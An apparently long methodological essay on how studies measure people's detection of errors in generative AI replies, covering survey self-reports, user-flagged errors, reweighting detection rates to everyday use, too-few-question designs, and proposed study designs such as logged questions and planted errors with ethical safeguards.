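Surveys reach many more people but depend on what people report about themselves. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, published in September 2026, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. In one question, they asked people to describe in their own words whether they check results from generative AI, and if so why and how. Several of the authors work for Google, which sells AI products.

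Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said "always". Another 24% said they rarely or never check. Some of them trusted the AI, some used it only for unimportant things, and some said checking would defeat the purpose of saving time.

The 75% includes some respondents who meant that they read the reply for grammar, tone or relevance, so it is not the share of people who verify facts. Only 25% mentioned comparing the reply with another source, although others may do so without having mentioned it. People may also overstate a habit that sounds responsible. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, page logs showed that about a third of participants never opened an ordinary web page. The two groups are too different to compare directly, but logs can at least show whether a person looked anything up.

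In the survey, 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. That awareness may do little to help someone reading a particular reply that looks fine. Some respondents (11%) said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that people with this habit will skip the check when a reply contains only errors that are hard to spot.

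### Errors that users flag

Many chatbots let users mark a reply as wrong. The marked conversations are a biased sample for studying whether users detect errors, because they include only errors that somebody noticed. They do provide real errors from ordinary use, with questions that no researcher had to invent.

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. Users notice 60 of the obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones, and flag half of those they notice in each group. The flagged sample contains 30 obvious errors and 5 subtle ones. If researchers show these 35 errors to new participants who are just as observant as the original users, the participants will catch about 53% of them. The detection rate for all 200 errors is 35%.

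Users also don't flag everything they notice. The researcher who saw "GPT-4" in place of "GPT-4v" and moved on would probably not have flagged anything. Other flags may be mistaken, such as one from a person who thinks accurate information about vaccines is propaganda, so someone has to check each flagged reply before a study can treat it as an error.

Testing a new model on prompts that users flagged is a form of adversarial question selection, since each prompt was chosen because an earlier reply was apparently wrong. Part of any improvement may therefore be regression to the mean. The new model may also make fewer of the errors that users complain about but just as many of the ones they miss. To find the missed errors, researchers have to check a random sample of unflagged conversations.

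## Estimating error detection in ordinary use

A detection rate from selected questions can be converted into an estimate for everyday use if researchers know what kinds of error users meet and how often. They sort the errors into kinds, measure the detection rate for each kind, and weight each rate by how common that kind is:

D = Σ wₖdₖ

D is the everyday detection rate, wₖ is the share of everyday errors that are of kind *k*, dₖ is the detection rate for that kind, and Σ means the products are added up over all kinds.

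Suppose people detect 70% of errors that clash with common knowledge and 15% of errors in obscure details. A researcher builds a test from questions the model fails, and 90% of the resulting errors concern obscure details. Participants would detect 20.5% of all the errors in the test (0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 15%). If only 40% of everyday errors concern obscure details, the same people would detect 48% of errors in everyday use (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 15%). The test gives a lower rate because it contains a larger share of the errors people usually miss.

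The weights are shares of errors, which can differ greatly from shares of questions. If qₖ is the share of questions of kind *k* and eₖ is the error share among the answers to them, then

wₖ = qₖeₖ ÷ Σ qⱼeⱼ

where the sum again covers every kind. Suppose 90% of questions concern common knowledge and the model gets 2% of them wrong, while 10% concern obscure details and it gets 12% of those wrong. Obscure details then account for 40% of the errors (1.2 ÷ 3.0). A researcher who weighted by questions would put everyday detection at 64.5% instead of 48%.

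To find the weights, somebody has to check a random sample of everyday replies and sort the errors by kind. The sample need not be huge. AuthenHallu, the set of checked chatbot conversations, contains 157 factual errors. If 40% of the errors in a random sample of that size were obscure, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points on that share and 4 points on D, treating the two detection rates as known. The kinds must be recognisable without knowing who caught the error. "Hard to spot" would not work as a kind, because it already assumes how often users catch such errors.

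D counts every error equally, although some do more harm than others. If errors in obscure details did five times as much harm as other errors, the harm-weighted detection rate would be about 28% ((0.6 × 70% + 5 × 0.4 × 15%) ÷ (0.6 + 5 × 0.4)).

### Missing kinds and changing rates

The weighting is valid only if every kind of error in everyday use appears in the test and people detect each kind at the same rate in both settings.

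If a test leaves out a kind of error, it can't provide a detection rate for that kind. Suppose a quarter of everyday errors are advice that is wrong for the user's circumstances, and the test includes none. If people detect 48% of the other errors, the everyday detection rate could be anywhere from 36% (0.75 × 48%), if they miss all the bad advice, to 61%, if they catch all of it. Publishing that range is better than assuming people catch bad advice as often as other errors.

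A dataset drawn from real conversations can still leave out some kinds of conversation. Ren and colleagues excluded stories, computer code and long conversations from AuthenHallu, so it can't be used to weight errors in them. They also removed any conversation in which personal names had been blanked out for privacy, so questions about particular people may be scarce.

The second assumption fails if people behave differently in the test than in ordinary use. They may be more suspicious because the test contains more errors, or more careful because someone is watching. If people detect 70% of common-knowledge errors in a test but only 50% while skimming replies at home, the everyday detection rate is 36% instead of 48%, even if the weights are correct.

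Reweighting also fails if errors of the same kind differ between the test and everyday use. The obscure details in a test might be the founding dates of small towns, while those in everyday use might be the opening hours of a museum the user has visited. Splitting the kinds more finely reduces this problem but leaves fewer errors of each kind. In a 20-error test that is 90% obscure, only two errors contradict common knowledge, yet they would carry 60% of the weight in the everyday estimate, D. If detection rates vary between questions of the same kind with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the margin of error on D is about 17 points, however many people take the test. With ten errors of each kind, it would be about 9 points.

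### Why six questions are a small sample

Researchers routinely treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, but they less often treat their questions that way. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain why both samples matter. If every participant sees the same few questions, recruiting more people gives a more precise result for those questions, but the study still has only a few questions to generalise from. One review they cite found an average of 80 participants and only 12 items per study.

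The linguist and psychologist Herbert Clark criticised this habit in research on language in 1973 and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Wolsiefer, discussing tests of implicit attitudes, writes that researchers who ignore variation between items can generalise to new participants only if those participants see exactly the same items. The mistake can also produce false findings. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with verbal materials. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only between participants, or only between items, reported a nonexistent effect at least ten times as often as they should have, which would raise an intended false-positive rate of 5% to at least 50%.

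Yazan and colleagues' experiment, in which 199 people answered six questions with a chatbot's help, shows how much the results can depend on the questions. Their regressions estimate how much questions and participants vary in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is a probability. A log-odds of 0 is a 50% chance, 1 is 73% and −1 is 27%. The table converts the results for the neutral chatbot's wrong answers into percentages.

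| Outcome when the chatbot was wrong | Standard deviation between questions | Standard deviation between participants | Typical person and question | Questions one standard deviation either side | Participants one standard deviation either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant chose the right answer | 1.86 | 1.02 | 15% | 3% to 53% | 6% to 33% |
| Participant agreed with the chatbot | 0.63 | 1.42 | 35% | 23% to 51% | 12% to 69% |

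Whether people found the right answer depended more on the question than on the person, but the person mattered more for whether they agreed with the chatbot's wrong answer, which is closer to failing to detect the error. The four answer options probably explain much of this difference, because a person who rejects the chatbot's answer must still choose among the other three, which is much harder on some questions. Yazan and colleagues report that sources disagreed most about when a country first recognised internet access as a basic right, and that participants did worst on that question.

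For right answers, adding participants would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from having only six questions. The uncertainty from the questions is roughly the standard deviation between them divided by the square root of their number, which is 1.86 ÷ √6, or 0.76. The equivalent for participants is 1.02 ÷ √199, or 0.07. Even with unlimited participants, the 95% confidence interval for the 15% would run from about 4% to 44%. Sixty questions would narrow it to about 10% to 22%. For agreement with wrong answers, six questions and unlimited participants would give an interval of about 25% to 48%.

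These intervals are somewhat too narrow, because six questions are also too few to measure how much questions vary. A standard deviation calculated from six values drawn from a bell curve has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. The 0.63 for agreement could therefore be as high as 1.5, about the same as the figure for participants. Yazan and colleagues conclude that agreement depends mostly on the participant and that the question plays no meaningful role. Six questions, five of them written by one team from one theory, are weak support for the second claim.

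Yazan and colleagues did treat the questions as a sample in their analysis, using a mixed model, a regression that allows for variation between both participants and questions. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), by Judd, Westfall and Kenny, recommends this method and demonstrates it on well-known datasets. A mixed model widens the confidence interval to account for chance in which questions were sampled, but it cannot correct for the way researchers chose them. The interval covers other questions of the same sort, here those that Yazan and colleagues might have written to exploit the same weakness.

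A study can include more questions without asking each participant to answer more of them. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 people each respond to 15 items. The study has 15 items in total if everyone sees the same set, 45 if three groups of ten each see a separate set, and 450 if each person sees a different set. Giving each person a different set always yields more statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, than giving everyone the same one.

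In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants made 597 judgements of wrong answers, about 100 for each question. With a pool of 60 questions, each wrong answer would have had about ten judgements. The participants' work would have been the same, but the researchers would have had to write and check ten times as many questions.

### Does the direction of an effect carry over better than its size?

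Many papers compare two versions of a system rather than try to estimate how often people detect errors in everyday use. They conclude, for example, that a new interface helps people notice errors. That conclusion can hold in everyday use even if every percentage in the study would be different there.

Suppose an interface raises detection by 10 percentage points for errors that clash with common knowledge and by 2 points for obscure ones. Detection then rises by 2.8 points in the test, where 90% of errors are obscure, and by 6.8 points in everyday use, where 40% are. The interface raises detection for any mix of the two kinds, but the size of the gain depends on the mix.

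An interface's effect on error detection can reverse between the test and everyday use if the interface helps with some errors and hurts with others. Links to sources might help people catch an error they already half suspect, but make an obscure falsehood look well supported. Suppose detection rises by 10 points for common-knowledge errors and falls by 3 for obscure ones. If common-knowledge errors make up 10% of errors in the test and 60% in everyday use, overall detection falls by 1.7 points in the test and rises by 4.8 in everyday use. The direction of the effect in the test is therefore a safer guide to everyday use than its size, but only if the direction is the same for nearly all common kinds of error.

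An average across selected questions cannot establish whether an interface helps users detect errors in ordinary use. Researchers would do better to test the interface on several deliberately different kinds of question and report the effect on each. Results on payment, for example, have varied. When an AI was wrong, payment improved people's answers about films and, combined with feedback, their answers to reasoning puzzles. But the paid freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study still became more confident in a model's wrong answers. Similarly, the reminder that Bo and colleagues tested made people significantly more selective about advice on law-school questions but not about advice on the contents of jars.

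Claims about the direction of an effect also need enough questions. Yazan and colleagues used a mixed model that lets questions differ in how often people agree with the chatbot but assumes that a warm tone has the same effect on every question. For wrong answers, they estimated that effect at 0.72 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.33 (p = 0.030). If the true effect varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would rise to about 0.39 and the p-value to about 0.06. Six questions are too few to tell whether it varies that much. Judd and colleagues recommend models that allow for such variation.

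An interface that reliably raises detection may not increase the number of correct verdicts. Suppose it raises the detection rate by 10 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 5. If 50% of answers are wrong, the share of correct verdicts rises by 2.5 points (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5). If 5% are wrong, it falls by about 4 points (0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 5). The interface increases correct verdicts only if more than a third of the answers are wrong. An interface that helps people notice errors in a study on selected questions could therefore make their verdicts less accurate overall in ordinary use, where errors are rarer.

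### Designs that come closer to ordinary use

Four kinds of study could supply the missing information. They differ in what they cost, what they make realistic and whom they might harm.

| Design | Main cost | Realistic | Unrealistic | Main ethical problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged questions, with extra wrong answers | Checking replies | Questions and errors | Participants did not ask the questions | Privacy of the original users |
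| Participants' own questions | Checking replies, few of which are wrong | People, questions and errors | People know that researchers are watching | Participants may act on errors before researchers find them |
| Different error shares for different groups | Many participants in the group that sees few errors | How rarely errors occur, in that group | Depends on where the questions come from | Minor, if participants learn the right answers afterwards |
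| Rare planted errors in field use | Access to a working system, and safeguards | People, questions and stakes | Errors | Misleading people who need the answer |

Researchers can draw real questions at random from a chatbot's records, check the replies and show them to participants. A random sample contains few errors, so they include a larger share of the wrong replies than of the right ones and record each reply's chance of being included. Unlike in ordinary adversarial question selection, these chances are known, so researchers can correct for the selection when they calculate the result.

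Finding the errors takes most of the effort. Suppose 100 of 2,000 logged replies are wrong. Researchers run software that flags 200 replies as suspicious, including 70 of the wrong ones. They check every flagged reply and a random tenth of the other 1,800, for a total of 380 checks. The unflagged sample contains about three errors, each of which counts as ten in the estimate.

If participants catch 60% of the flagged errors and 20% of the unflagged ones, the weighted detection rate is 48% ((70 × 60% + 30 × 20%) ÷ 100). Without the weights it would be about 58%, because the software mostly finds errors that people also find. The weighted estimate is uncertain because three errors represent 30% of the total, and a different three could change the result considerably. Checking more of the unflagged replies would reduce this uncertainty but take more work.

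Researchers would need to check some unflagged replies to find out what the software missed. When Ren and colleagues asked language models to find the errors in AuthenHallu, they judged the models' performance insufficient for real conversations. Newer models may do better, but researchers would still need this check.

AuthenHallu is the nearest example of this design. Ren and colleagues believe it is the first dataset for testing error-detection software that consists entirely of real conversations. They did not test which errors ordinary users would catch in the replies. A study of users could draw conversations from the same source, but at random instead of favouring typical ones.

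Participants in such a study would still be judging answers to other people's questions. They would not know the original users' circumstances as well as those users did, or have the same stake in the answers.

Participants can instead bring questions they already want to ask. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed academics doing this, but nobody counted the errors the academics missed. A larger study could recruit 200 people, record 20 replies for each and ask them to judge whether some of those replies were correct. If 5% of the replies were wrong, the 4,000 replies would include 200 errors. Checking every reply for ten minutes would take about 670 hours, and some would need a specialist. Researchers could reduce this time by checking every reply that a participant doubted and a random sample of the rest, then weighting the sampled replies to account for those left unchecked.

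Each error in this design comes from a different question, so the study covers a far broader range of questions than most experiments. But because only one person sees each error, researchers cannot tell whether that person missed it because it was subtle or because they were careless. Participants may also withhold embarrassing questions. If researchers find that someone has believed a false answer about a medicine, they have to tell that person promptly, so they cannot leave all the checking until the end of the study.

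Researchers can test whether detection rates from a test with many errors carry over to ordinary use by randomly assigning groups to different shares of wrong answers. All groups judge the same wrong answers, mixed with different numbers of right ones. If each person judges 20 answers, collecting 1,000 judgements of wrong answers takes 100 participants when 50% of the answers are wrong, and 1,000 participants when 5% are. Researchers can then estimate how far detection falls as errors become rarer, and use that estimate to correct other studies.

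The existing examples, by Epping and colleagues and by Anthis and colleagues, used medical images and diagrams. A version with written chatbot answers would need to give each group a realistic amount of experience, because people who see only 20 answers may not notice whether one or three are wrong.

Researchers can plant rare errors in ordinary use and measure how often users notice them. Airport security uses a version of this design when scanning software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag to see whether the screener reports it. A chatbot study would alter an occasional reply to users who had agreed to take part. If 2,000 people each sent ten requests a day for two weeks and the researchers altered one reply in 200, they would collect 1,400 errors. This would raise the overall error share by only half a percentage point, so people would have little reason to become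 more suspicious.

Users do not report every error they notice, so researchers would also have to ask them to judge a random selection of altered and unaltered replies. Researchers would need to correct each planted error before anyone acted on it. The correction would make the user warier, so only each user's response to the first planted error they saw would reflect their ordinary behaviour.

The largest obstacle to planting errors in chatbot replies is the harm they could cause. Researchers should not give a false drug dose to someone who may take the drug, and the same caution applies to legal and financial advice. But people often ask chatbots about these subjects, and a study that excluded such questions would miss the cases where detection matters most. Researchers would also have to show that the planted errors resembled the model's own.

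Logged questions are probably the best place to start, because they supply both the weights and a large, varied set of real errors. Checking the replies takes the most effort, but later studies that use the same set can reuse the results. To measure the effect of suspicion, researchers could show these errors to one group, mixed with correct replies in a realistic proportion. They could also run a smaller study of participants' own questions to see whether the people who ask are better at catching errors than strangers. Planting errors in field use makes sense only for harmless topics, such as films or sports results.

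### What a study should report about its questions

Readers can apply a detection rate to other questions only if they know how the researchers arrived at the ones in the study. Some of this information takes a sentence, and the rest fits in a table or a data file:

- **Source and filters.** The paper should name the pool of candidate questions and give the number left after each step. Ren and colleagues do this well enough for a reader to see that stories and code account for nearly half of the conversations that passed the earlier filters.
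- **The selection rule.** If the researchers chose questions because a model failed them, readers need the model's version, the date, whether it could search the web, how many times it answered each question and how many failures were required. If the researchers wrote questions from a theory, they should report how often the model actually got each one wrong.
- **The origin of the wrong answers.** Participants may have seen live replies, saved ones or planted errors, and the paper should print the exact text of any reply that the researchers saved, edited or wrote.
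- **Reference answers.** The paper should explain who checked them, how many questions the check eliminated and when it took place. Yazan and colleagues monitored their answers throughout the experiment. Suriname was the country with the most forest per person while they were collecting data, but Guyana had overtaken it by late November, so a researcher who reused the question afterwards would have marked a correct answer wrong.
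- **What participants experienced.** This includes the error share, anything participants were told about the AI's accuracy, and whether they received feedback.
- **Results for each question.** For every wrong answer, a table should give the number of people who saw it and the number who judged it wrong, along with the false alarm rate for the right answer to the same question if the study used one. Other researchers can then sort the errors into kinds and apply their own weights.
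- **Variation between questions.** The paper should report the standard deviations for both questions and participants, and a confidence interval that allows for both. If it compares two interfaces, it should also report how much the difference between them varies from question to question.

The abstract should also state the scope of the result, because many readers will see nothing else. For the test at the start of this section, it could read "Participants detected 20% of the errors in a set of questions chosen because the model failed them, nine-tenths of which concerned obscure details." "Users detect only 20% of AI errors" would be misleading because it omits which errors the figure describes.
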